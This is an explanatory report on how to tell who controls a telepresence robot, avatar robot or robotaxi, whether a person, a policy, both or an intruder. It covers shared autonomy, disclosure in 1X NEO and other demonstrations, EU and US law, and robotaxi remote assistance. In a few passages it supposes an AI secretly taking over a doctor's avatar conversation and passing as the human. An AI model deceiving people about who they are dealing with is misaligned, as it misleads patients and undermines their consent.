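# Verifying who controls a telepresence or avatar robot

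## What does it mean to control a robot, and who needs to know?

A telepresence or avatar robot lets a remote person see, speak or act as if present. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) describes a study in which a caregiver used one to visit and chat with elderly people in their homes every day. A program can also control such a robot, alone or together with a person, and so can an intruder who breaks into the system. Control attribution means establishing which of these produced a given action, and identifying the particular person or program. The answer matters to people near the robot, the company that runs it and anyone who must decide who pays for damage.

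Suppose a robot arm clearing a kitchen table knocks over a glass. A person in another city may have been moving the arm and misjudged a distance on a flat video image. Or the arm may have been running a policy, a program (usually a trained neural network) that turns a robot's observations into actions, and the policy may have failed to detect clear glass against a pale table. The person and the policy may also have been controlling the arm together, with the person pushing it toward a plate, the policy bending its path toward a cup, and the glass standing in the combined path. Or someone with a stolen password may have knocked the glass over on purpose. A camera in the kitchen could record much the same video in all four cases.

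### The control loop

A robot repeats a loop, usually many times a second. Sensors record the state of the robot and its surroundings. For example, encoders measure the positions of its joints, and cameras show the objects around it. A person or a program then decides what to do next. The controller, a computer that runs the robot's control software, turns that decision into commands, the motors move the joints, and the sensors record the new state. *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), written for legislators by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, explains that a small computer called a servo drive delivers current to each motor according to the controller's commands. Those commands can have the same form whether they began with a hand on a joystick or with a neural network. This is the basic reason why movement alone may not reveal who or what is controlling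 the robot.

Decisions about what a robot does are made at several levels. In FAI's scheme, a motion is a single movement, such as changing the angle of the gripper. An action is a sequence of motions, such as picking up a cup, and a task is a sequence of actions, such as stocking a shelf. Someone or something has to break the task into actions and the actions into motions, and a person can do both, one or neither.

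A person who controls a robot at the highest level only sets a goal. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* shows how much the level of control can vary within one system. It describes an experimental kitchen with three settings, where users command robots by eye tracking and by EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. In the most automated setting, the user picks a food or drink and the robot does all the travelling and handling. In the middle setting, the user selects objects, gives high-level commands and picks a landmark, and the robot finds its own way there. In the most manual setting, the user also steers the robot to the landmark.

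A person can also step in after the program has made a plan but before the robot carries it out. For example, the arm's software proposes moving the glass first and waits for approval. Remote assistance for automated vehicles is similar, in that a person gives advice or permission while the vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, by contrast, a person outside the vehicle directly controls its steering and speed. At a lower level of control, a person can correct a movement already under way, such as by nudging the arm clear of the glass while the policy keeps reaching for the plate.

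Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance who directs its movements, and in its fullest form the person commands every joint. In *Telepresence* (1980), the essay that introduced the word, Minsky imagined a jacket lined with sensors and muscle-like motors. Mechanical hands elsewhere would reproduce each motion of the wearer's arm, hand and fingers, and would send back images and sensations of touch. The older words "teleoperator" and "telefactor" described the outgoing commands, but Minsky wanted a name that stressed the returning sensations. Even with this much control, the person may choose a movement while the equipment sets its size. The essay describes a helmet that an engineer, Steve Moulton, linked to a rooftop camera so that when the wearer's head turned 30 degrees, the camera turned 60.

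In shared autonomy, a human and a policy both shape the robot's actions. They may divide the work by phase. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) cites a prosthetic wrist that a vision program helps to orient as it approaches an object, while the wearer decides when to change phase and makes the final grasp. The human and the policy may also both contribute to a single movement, as in *SAPS* (2026), which blends an operator's commands with the output of a pretrained policy. The rule that sets how much weight each receives is called arbitration.

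The weights can change, and the operator may not notice. The system in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) moves gradually between direct teleoperation and full autonomy. It uses the operator's gaze and the arm's motion to estimate which object the operator wants, then guides the arm accordingly. Compared with two other shared-autonomy methods, it cut operators' control input by at least 60 percent and the time to retrieve an object by at least 61 percent. Participants still reported a high sense of control. An operator may therefore say "I was moving the arm" in good faith after supplying little of the motion.

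### Three questions about control

The question "Who was in control?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a person, a policy or a mixture of the two produced the action. The second is which person or policy it was, since a company may employ many operators and may replace a policy overnight. The third is who had the authority to control the robot, or who bears responsibility for the result.

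Answering one of these questions gives only limited help with the others. Even if some hesitation in the arm's path showed convincingly that a person had moved it, that person could be the operator on duty, a colleague using the operator's login or an intruder. Even if a reliable log showed that it was the operator, they might have been following a supervisor's instructions or working from video that arrived a second late, and the law might place liability on the employer or the manufacturer instead. Conversely, a company can pay for the glass without anyone ever finding out what knocked it over.

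*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing a hospital robot by its abilities, the kinds of advice the AI can give, how far the work can go without steady human input, and who chooses the goals, approves risky steps, can overrule the machine and answers for the outcome. A single autonomy label hides these distinctions. Maure and Bruno note that designers may prefer a less autonomous robot where a task needs a clear chain of accountability. That choice helps only if someone can later show that the person in the chain had control.

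### Four false claims

Verification has to catch false claims as well as fill gaps in knowledge. One such claim is that a robot is acting autonomously when a person is controlling it. Robotics researchers call this set-up the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person, often hidden from the user, operates some or all of a robot's senses and movements. It is a convenient way to study an interaction before the technology for it works, but critics object that it deceives the user and requires the operator to take part in the deception.

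Maure and Bruno reviewed 70 studies, from 2019 to mid-2023, of socially assistive robots, which help people through social interaction. In 22 of the studies, a person handled at least part of the robot's sensing or acting. Users knew the robot's level of autonomy in ten of these 22 (45.5 percent), but in eight of those ten they were operating the robot themselves. Somebody else operated the robot in the other 14 studies, and users knew its level of autonomy in only two of them, both of which showed the operator's face on the robot's screen. The numbers are small and the search terms favoured robots with some autonomy, so these results don't show how common hidden operators are in robotics generally.

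The reverse deception is passing off an AI as a person. Someone who meets a doctor or a relative through an avatar robot cares that the other person is there. If an AI took over the voice, gaze and gestures while the doctor saw another patient, the robot might behave much as before. Partial substitution is harder to judge, such as when the doctor does the talking and an AI supplies the nods.

An intruder may also pass for the authorised operator. A test that tells humans from machines can then correctly report that a human is moving the robot and still miss the fraud. Minsky expected telepresence to protect nuclear plants against theft and sabotage, because everything would enter and leave through machines that computers or "skeptical people" could monitor for unusual activity. This argument assumes that the people watching can tell who is controlling the machines. The intruder could also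 be a program using stolen credentials.

The remaining false claim is denying control after the robot causes harm. The operator blames the policy, the company blames the operator, or both blame a hacker. Shared autonomy makes such denials hard to refute because they may be partly true. An observer who suspects a hidden operator can ask probing questions or cut the connection while the robot is running, but refuting a denial made a month after the accident requires evidence that somebody has already preserved.

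### What different observers can see

How much of this someone can check depends on their role. The comparison below assumes a commercial robot whose maker or operating company keeps the detailed records.

| Observer | What they can observe | What they must take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Movements, speech, lights and any face on the screen, as they happen | The source of the commands and the identity of whoever sends them |
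| Owner | All of that, plus the app, the settings and the network traffic | What happens on the company's servers, and who works there |
| Accident investigator | The damaged scene, the robot, its stored data, and any logs the company hands over or the law compels it to produce | Whether the logs are complete and unaltered |
| Court | Documents, testimony and expert analysis | The event itself |

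An owner can learn less than it might seem about who is controlling a robot. A burst of network traffic while the arm moves could come from a remote program as well as a remote person. Most of today's highly autonomous robots compute on board, but FAI notes that only motion control strictly has to run there, and that the planning of actions could in theory move to cloud computers. Cutting the connection gives better evidence, mainly when the arm keeps working. If it goes on clearing the table offline, it is working without a live remote operator at that moment. If it stops, it may have lost its operator, its cloud policy or simply a signal that its safety software requires. Neither result shows who controlled the arm before the test.

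Investigators and courts can obtain much more information, but later and secondhand. The company with the best records may benefit from a particular explanation of the broken glass, so its logs are stronger evidence when a source it doesn't control confirms them.

### Why "autonomous" does not settle the matter

ISO 8373:2021, the standard vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and requires a robot to have "a degree" of it (ISO, 2021). A note to the definition says that the degree can be evaluated for a particular application by the quality of the decision-making and the independence from humans, and cites a technical report on medical electrical equipment for an example of metrics. The definition and its note give no scale of their own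 and do not cover a machine whose control passes between a person and a program in the middle of a task, so looking up whether a robot is autonomous does not settle who controls it.

ISO's vocabulary gives a teleoperated remote manipulator as an example of a "robotic device", a mechanism that lacks some of the characteristics of a robot. The kitchen arm is therefore a robot when its policy is running but arguably only a robotic device when a person commands every joint, even though the hardware is the same. FAI avoids this result by treating autonomy as a property of the control system, not the hardware.

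FAI's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) argues that the limited guidance leads legislators to use a robot's shape as a stand-in for its autonomy. Senators Cassidy and Coons, in their Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025, define a humanoid by its head, torso, arms and legs, or by its resemblance to a human silhouette. It is unclear whether this definition covers two-armed robots on wheels, which can have the same remote-access weaknesses.

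The think tank's own scheme sorts control systems by who does the planning. In a non-autonomous system, such as a teleoperated robot, a human plans both the actions and the motions. A low-autonomy system plans its own motions within action sequences that people specify in advance. A high-autonomy system also generates the actions, as when a robot works out how to load a dishwasher. This scheme is far more precise than the ISO note, but it assigns each layer of planning to either a person or a program, so it poorly describes an arm whose path both are shaping at once.

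Labels can also hide a person's involvement entirely. Maure and Bruno count a capability as the robot's own if the robot can manage it alone, even when a human operator can take over. A robot in their "fully autonomous" class could therefore have had a person at the controls for part of a session, and so could a robot that plays through a fixed script with no AI. This rule makes sense for their aim of finding out which capabilities researchers had automated, but readers can't use it to determine who was acting at a given minute.

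*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes two senses of autonomy, self-sufficiency (the ability to perform a task without outside help) and self-directedness (the ability to choose one's own goals). A robot arm that clears the table unaided on its owner's instructions is self-sufficient but not self-directed. Autonomy can also vary by task, so the arm might need an operator to find a glass but not to lift it.

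ISO is revising its vocabulary and lists the draft, ISO (2025), as in its enquiry phase with members. The draft leaves the definition of autonomy and its note almost unchanged, but its entries on operation are more useful for attribution. It defines an "operator" as a person designated to change parameters and programs and to start, monitor and stop the robot. An accident report could therefore correctly name an operator who never sent a movement command, whereas in research on teleoperation the operator is usually the person who sends the commands. In "semi-autonomous mode", a program and a person's inputs determine the motion together. The person can override the program to steer, and the program can override the person to avoid a collision. An investigator could not tell from a log that records only this mode which of them prevailed in an accident. The draft also defines a "single point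 of control", under which only one source can start the robot moving and no other source can override it. That would rule out commands from a second source, but someone would still have to establish who, or what, was using the one source.

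## Are people told when a person is operating the robot?

The simplest way for people to learn who is operating a robot is for the company behind it to tell them, but companies do this unevenly. Someone who buys a home robot may have read about its remote operators before ordering, while a dinner guest in the same house may never have heard of them. A promotional video can reach millions of viewers without any label. The law is uneven too. The European Union's main disclosure rule for AI deals with machines that people might mistake for humans, but the best-known disputes about humanoid robots concern human operators whose actions people might attribute to the machine.

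### A session with NEO

NEO is a humanoid home robot from 1X Technologies, a California company. 1X opened preorders on October 28, 2025, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as working "autonomously by default". For a chore the robot hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a session in Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee guides it remotely.

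When an owner uses the phone app to add laundry to NEO's list of chores and pick a time, it is hard to tell who will do the folding. 1X's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot Order Today*, lists folding laundry among the jobs that NEO takes on at the click of a button, but the product page gives laundry as its example of a job for Expert Mode.

An Expert who takes on a job is a 1X employee based in the United States and cannot take control without the owner's approval, according to Lewis (2025), in *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores*. At the agreed time, the Expert puts on a virtual-reality (VR) headset, picks up two motion controllers and sees the home through the robot's cameras. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* identifies the headset as a Quest 3, a consumer model. Such equipment gives the Expert little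 sense of whether an object is soft or fragile, so they have to work slowly and mostly by eye.

1X writes that the Expert can "remotely supervise" the robot's actions. That phrase could also describe someone who watches and steps in only when something goes wrong. In 2025, reporters saw people teleoperating the robot.

The owner can mark no-go zones where the operator cannot send the robot, and 1X can blur people in the operator's view. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has also ruled out having the robot lift anything very heavy, hot or sharp. An owner can test a no-go zone by watching where the robot walks, but can't see whether the blurring works because the picture appears inside a headset somewhere else.

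People in the room get one visible signal when an Expert is operating NEO. Lewis reports that the lights around its ears, which 1X calls Emotive Ear Rings, change colour. On the product page, 1X describes the rings only as a display of "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)", so a visitor might mistake the change for a battery warning. The owner can also pilot NEO with a phone app and a VR device, and 1X does not say whether the rings mark those sessions too. The robot's own software presumably sets the colour according to the mode it has registered, so an intruder who had taken over that software might be able to choose the colour.

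Recordings from a session can be kept and used after it ends. 1X uses data from real chores to train NEO's AI. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes the company's assurances that it does not sell the data or build a profile of the owner, and that owners can opt out. Børnich told the *Wall Street Journal* that anyone who buys the robot in 2026 has accepted a "social contract" in which 1X needs their data to improve it. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, warned TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". An owner who opts out later may therefore stop future use of their recordings without removing what the model has already learned.

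### What NEO does alone

In October 2025, *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern tested NEO before its launch. During the test, the operator introduced themselves as "a remote operator in a different room in the building", according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). The robot did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025). Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes Stern's description of the robot nearly toppling over while closing a dishwasher and taking two minutes to fold a shirt.

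1X's launch video mixed autonomous and remotely operated actions. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who had watched the footage but not tried the robot, pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes as autonomous, in which NEO gets the door and puts away dishes. Børnich replied that every action shown with text from the AI planner was "100% autonomous", and said he hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous" robot in 2026. The video is compatible with the press test, because a robot can put away dishes by itself in a chosen scene and still need an operator for everything a journalist asks of it.

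1X has since claimed much more, announcing that a new program, the 1X World Model, lets NEO generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios". The model produces a video of what should happen next, and the robot tries to act it out. eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* also reports limits that 1X admits. Some generated videos look right but get depth or physics slightly wrong, so the robot's hand misses its grasp, and pouring remains difficult. Generating several videos and choosing the best one raises the success rate.

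In July 2026, 1X showed new hands that could screw in a light bulb and pick grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), summarizing *WIRED*'s reporting, says that some movements in the demonstration were preprogrammed or remotely controlled. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. 1X does not really dispute this. In a conversation recounted in Koetsier's *Neo's amazing new hands*, Dar Sleeper of 1X said he expected NEO to ship with hardware that its AI could not yet fully use, and to improve through software updates.

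In October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but working under an operator in a VR headset. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X planned its first deliveries to private customers for the end of 2026. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, Børnich wrote of expanding tests in employees' homes until the product was ready for a general audience.

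1X's claim that NEO has specific autonomous skills, such as walking to a person, getting the door and putting away dishes, is plausible, and NEO may well have others. There is much less evidence that it can do a household's chores unaided. The product page gives no success rates and no figure for the share of working time without an operator, so a buyer cannot tell how often the "by default" claim will hold.

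Figure, a rival maker of humanoids, has published a more informative claim, which shows what "autonomous" meant in its test and how often the robot failed. Token Runner reports that Figure tested its robot in 30 homes that were new to it, and that pretraining on human video raised the robot's success rate from 9 to 56 percent. If a person had to intervene for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure. However, Figure was testing its own product, and the rule as quoted covers only interventions for safety.

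### Shops, stages and training rooms

Remote operation outside the home ranges from a few seconds of help to full control. In Japan, Telexistence runs robots that restock drinks from behind the shelves of convenience stores. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that about 60 workers in Manila, in the Philippines, each monitored around 50 of these robots. The robots usually worked on their own, but about 4 percent of the time one dropped a can or otherwise failed, and a worker used a VR headset and joysticks to take over. A shop sign reading "operated from the Philippines" or "autonomous robot" would mislead most of the time. An accurate notice would have to explain that a person abroad watches the robot and can step in.

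The Dawn café in Tokyo tells customers that people operate its robots, because the operators are the attraction. They are people who have difficulty leaving home, and they serve and talk to customers through small robots called OriHime. The deception to worry about there would be an AI posing as one of the operators.

Tesla was less clear at its "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles on October 10, 2024, where its Optimus humanoids walked among the guests, served drinks and chatted. Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas wrote afterwards that the robots had relied on teleoperation. Robert Scoble, a technology commentator who attended, reported that humans were assisting remotely, though an engineer had told him the robots used AI to walk. Guests who asked got inconsistent answers. The voice from one Optimus told a guest that a human was assisting it that day, while the voice from another joked about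 the question. Guests who didn't ask, and people who watched clips at home, could easily have missed that humans were involved.

Honda was open about its operator at CEATEC, a Japanese technology fair, in October 2026. Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026) describes a staff member running the stationary avatar robot live from a small control room inside the exhibit. The operator assesses the situation and decides what to do. The AI estimates from the operator's eye and hand movements which object they want and how they mean to grasp it, then corrects the position and angle of the robot's hand. Fingertip sensors help it adjust the grip, and the operator's gloves vibrate to signal contact.

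In this case, the AI's contribution was hidden. Ubergizmo did not verify which kinds of assistance were active in the demonstration, and a spectator would have had trouble doing so. If the hand closed neatly on a screwdriver, the operator might have aimed well or the AI might have corrected a poor aim. Telling visitors that a person is in control doesn't tell them how much of the work the AI is doing.

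Some people operate robots with no customer present. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. His work produces data for training a policy to pour without him. No one in the training room needs protection from deception, but a clip of a session posted without a label would look like a robot making coffee by itself.

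### Labels on makers' videos

On October 28, 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers for any statement about autonomy, in the video or on the maker's page.

| Label | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 3 | Figure (three) |
| Partly labelled | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Not stated | 5 | Boston Dynamics (three), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1 | 1X |

This count of labels is small, and Token Runner cautions that a label does not establish what the robot did. The five unlabelled videos may show autonomous robots, teleoperated robots or preprogrammed movements, and counting the three "autonomous" labels does not independently confirm them. Figure and Boston Dynamics each supplied three of the videos, so the totals depend heavily on how those two companies label their videos.

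The count does show that viewers cannot tell from a missing label whether a person was steering. Unitree labelled one post "Fully Autonomous" in September 2026, then launched a new robot the following month in a post with 14.7 million impressions and no such label. The omission may mean that a person was steering the new robot, or only that the company left the label off. Token Runner found no video that indicated when a person was steering, although it could not check 1X's, which had no captions. Viewers can also miss a label that is there. 1X's post of its launch video on X had more than 69 million impressions but no label in its text, so viewers had to notice the words on the screen to know which scenes were autonomous.

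### Is an open operator acceptable?

Companies argue that teleoperation is useful now and leads to autonomy later. An operator can finish a chore that the robot can't do on its own, and the recording helps train the robot to do it. The chief executive of Zeroth, another robot maker, has argued that home robots will need teleoperation for safety. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, goes further and recommends selling NEO as a body for remote workers. A cleaner could then work in homes, hotels or care facilities many miles away, and 1X would have a service to sell long before its AI was ready. Crowe recommends this only if the company is "upfront about when robots are remotely controlled".

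Daring Fireball called NEO a scam, arguing that the robot was slow even with a human operator and that 1X was unlikely to reach any practical degree of autonomy. Gizmodo described the offer as paying $20,000 to invite a stranger into your home to "sort of do your chores". When TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes, 340 of 870 respondents chose "Sounds awful and a total breach of privacy". Another 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and only 48 were happy for the training to go ahead. Respondents chose to take part, so the poll doesn't measure public opinion, but it suggests that disclosure alone won't persuade everyone to consent.

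1X described Expert Mode on its order page from the start, its chief executive discussed it with reporters, and the operator in the press test spoke up, so the accusation that the company hides its operators from buyers is weak. A better criticism is that 1X's public wording does not specify which chores a person may operate the robot for, or how often. Verbs such as "guide" and "supervise" also make the person's part sound smaller than it was in the test. Crowe, although friendly to the business, also saw a major gap between what NEO could do and the autonomous robot that 1X was promising for 2026.

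Crowe's proposal would also protect the operator's anonymity, which is reasonable for a worker who sees inside strangers' homes through a camera all day. But an owner could then know that a person was operating the robot without knowing who it was. A company could preserve anonymity and still be able to identify the operator by showing the owner a staff number and keeping the name on file, provided that the file was accurate.

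### What the law requires

The most direct rule about a hidden AI is Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 sought extra time only for systems already on the market to meet a different Article 50 duty, the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content.

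If an AI took over a doctor's conversation with a patient through an avatar robot, Article 50(1) would require a notice, because the patient would still expect the doctor and the AI would not be obvious. If the AI also imitated the doctor's real voice or face, Article 50(4), on deepfakes, might also require the clinic to disclose the imitation. The law is less clear if the AI supplies only the nods, because Article 50 sets no threshold for how much of an encounter an AI must produce. Assistance like Honda's, which adjusts a grip on an object, probably falls outside the rule because the AI is not interacting directly with a person.

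Article 50 has no matching duty to reveal a hidden human. If visitors believe they are talking to an AI but a human operator is speaking, there is no AI conversation to disclose. Other EU laws may fill part of the gap. They will matter for NEO if 1X begins selling it in Europe (1X plans to ship outside the United States from 2027). The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that collect personal data to tell people why they collect it and who, or what kind of recipient, will receive it. This can reveal that a remote operator sees the robot's video, but not that the operator moves its arm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims and omissions that would change a consumer's decision to buy, so it could cover a false claim that a robot is autonomous.

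In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices and can apply to either kind of concealment. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Act does not require a robot to display who is controlling it. A seller could break the law by advertising a teleoperated robot as autonomous, but has a good defence if it clearly explains the operator's role before purchase.

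In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell and security-camera company, of letting employees and contractors view customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without proper consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete material derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. A newer private complaint about Meta's smart glasses concerns whether a reasonable consumer would expect a stranger to watch the footage (Fortune, 2026). Meta's contractors may review media that users share with its AI, and the company filters that material to remove identifying information. The case for telling the household is stronger with a robot, because its operator watches live and can also open drawers.

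Two other US actions concern human work that companies allegedly presented as AI, although neither involves a robot. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misleadingly claimed to eliminate human order-taking, when most orders through its own version of the system needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no civil penalty. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. The indictment alleges that Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed users' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. The SEC brought a parallel civil case.

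Both actions rest on what the companies told investors. A company that exaggerated its robot's autonomy while raising money could face the same charges, but they would not help a customer who had only chatted with the robot. California's 2019 bot law bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, which poorly describes a robot in a shop.

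| Rule | AI that people take for a human | Human that people take for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Notice required unless the AI is obvious | Not covered |
| EU data-protection law | Covers the use of personal data | Covers an operator's access to personal data |
| EU unfair-practices law | Covers misleading sales claims and omissions | Covers misleading sales claims and omissions |
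| FTC Act, Section 5 | Covers material deception of consumers | Covers material deception of consumers |
| US securities law | Covers misleading statements to investors | Covers misleading statements to investors, as in the Presto and Nate actions |
| California bot law | Covers some online sales and election messages | Not covered |

Visitors have the weakest protection. A plumber who meets NEO in a hallway is not a 1X customer or investor, so rules about sales claims and share offerings offer little help. In the EU, the plumber could expect a notice if an AI was speaking, and information about any personal data that 1X collected. Neither would necessarily reveal that a person was moving the robot's hands. In practice, the plumber would depend on the owner to mention it, or on knowing what the colour of the ear rings meant.

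## What do robotaxi records show about who was driving?

Robotaxis have a fuller public record of changes in control than home robots do. Companies that run them in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates selected incidents. In 2026, a US senator asked seven companies what their remote workers do. The answers and reports describe some people outside a vehicle who occasionally steer it and others who only answer queries from its software. The official forms do not always distinguish the two.

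### Advice and driving

The automated driving system (ADS), the equipment and software that drives the vehicle, stays in control during remote assistance but not during remote driving. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, led an industry group in writing a 2023 guide that distinguishes the two. Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so the company argues that neither its staff nor an intruder can drive one remotely. An intruder might still send bad advice, which the truck's software would have to reject.

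It is hard to tell from a record of "remote assistance" how much the person contributed, because the term covers very different amounts of human influence. A Waymo agent may check whether a car is clean, which has no effect on the steering, or suggest a path around an obstacle, which may determine most of the car's next movement. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, agents can approve a vehicle's proposal to make a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour.

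Tesla also allows remote driving. Its reply to the senator lists commands that operators can send, such as a short nudge forward or backward, a new destination or a system reboot. If everything else fails, an operator may take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says direct control lets an operator move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it.

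Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says it has never used remote driving, partly because connection delays matter much more when a person is steering. But if a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep out of the traffic lane at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not class this tool as remote driving, although the agent would decide when the car moved. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it described it in February 2026.

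### From a request to a movement

Suppose a delivery van is blocking a Waymo car's lane. The car's software can send a request for help, which Waymo's system assigns to an available agent with the right certification. Agents reply within seconds on average, and the car keeps control while it waits. Waymo says the software resolves the "vast majority" of requests by itself before an agent answers. If an agent answers, perhaps by suggesting a path around the van, the software checks the path against current conditions and can follow, delay or reject it. The agent then returns to a pool to await a request from any other car.

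In one video Waymo has published, the car waited to take the agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. A bystander would have seen the car wait, reverse and drive on, but could not have told when a person had contributed.

At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car typically stops before it requests help, and it sends its own plan with the request. A human agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a crowded pickup area.

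To reconstruct such an episode, an investigator needs the request, the reply, the software's response to the reply, and the time of each. The investigator needs the reply to know that someone answered the request, and the software's response to know whether the car followed the answer. Even when the car moves just after a reply, it might have made the same move without one, so whether the reply caused the move is a question for causal tests.

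The companies say they keep such records. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software and ties the session to that specialist's user ID. May Mobility records its agents' screens and adds their proposals to the vehicle's log, but after the session it does not keep the raw data that was streamed to them. Tesla logs every remote action. An outsider might be able to check such logs against a vehicle recorder.

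### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on February 3, 2026, with 14 questions about their remote operators. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's agents work overseas (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The companies' replies arrived between February 17 and March 26, and Markey's staff then sent follow-up questions. The resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), is based on the companies' own answers, not on inspections or logs.

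| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Remote driving allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, and 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the operator, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No |
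| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driver's licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. Only US staff handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions. Waymo says the arrangement helps it provide round-the-clock service as it expands internationally, and that other centres can take over if one fails. Markey objects that a foreign licence does not show that an agent knows US traffic law. The other companies require US licences, though Motional makes an exception for a few agents whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. Markey's concern is reasonable, since an agent may have to interpret an unfamiliar sign or signal. But a general driving licence is only a rough test of that skill, and Waymo also certifies agents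 for each type of request and retrains them every six months.

Markey's office also warned that late information could lead to dangerous advice. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second from the Philippines is short compared with the seconds an agent takes to read and answer a request. Delay matters far more when an operator is steering, but Tesla, the only company that lets its operators steer, gave no figure and said only that its system checks the connection before accepting a command. Each company sets its own limit, and several told Markey that their vehicles would pull over or stop if the connection failed.

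### How often do people intervene?

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information that would help competitors. Nuro also cited security and privacy, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. The reasons for remote help requests therefore changed, but the total number of requests could have gone up or down.

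Two companies also argued that the numbers would be misleading. May Mobility pointed out that the industry has no standard way to count interventions, so comparisons between companies would be unreliable. Waymo said that its cars sometimes ask for help even when they can confidently proceed, and that a raw count would include all the requests its software resolves alone. That is a fair objection to a raw count, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would exclude those requests.

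Markey's office concluded that the companies were hiding their vehicles' "true level of autonomy". Outsiders cannot check how autonomous the vehicles are because the companies have not disclosed how often people intervene. That silence is not evidence of frequent intervention, since a company with a low rate could also withhold it to keep rivals from following its progress.

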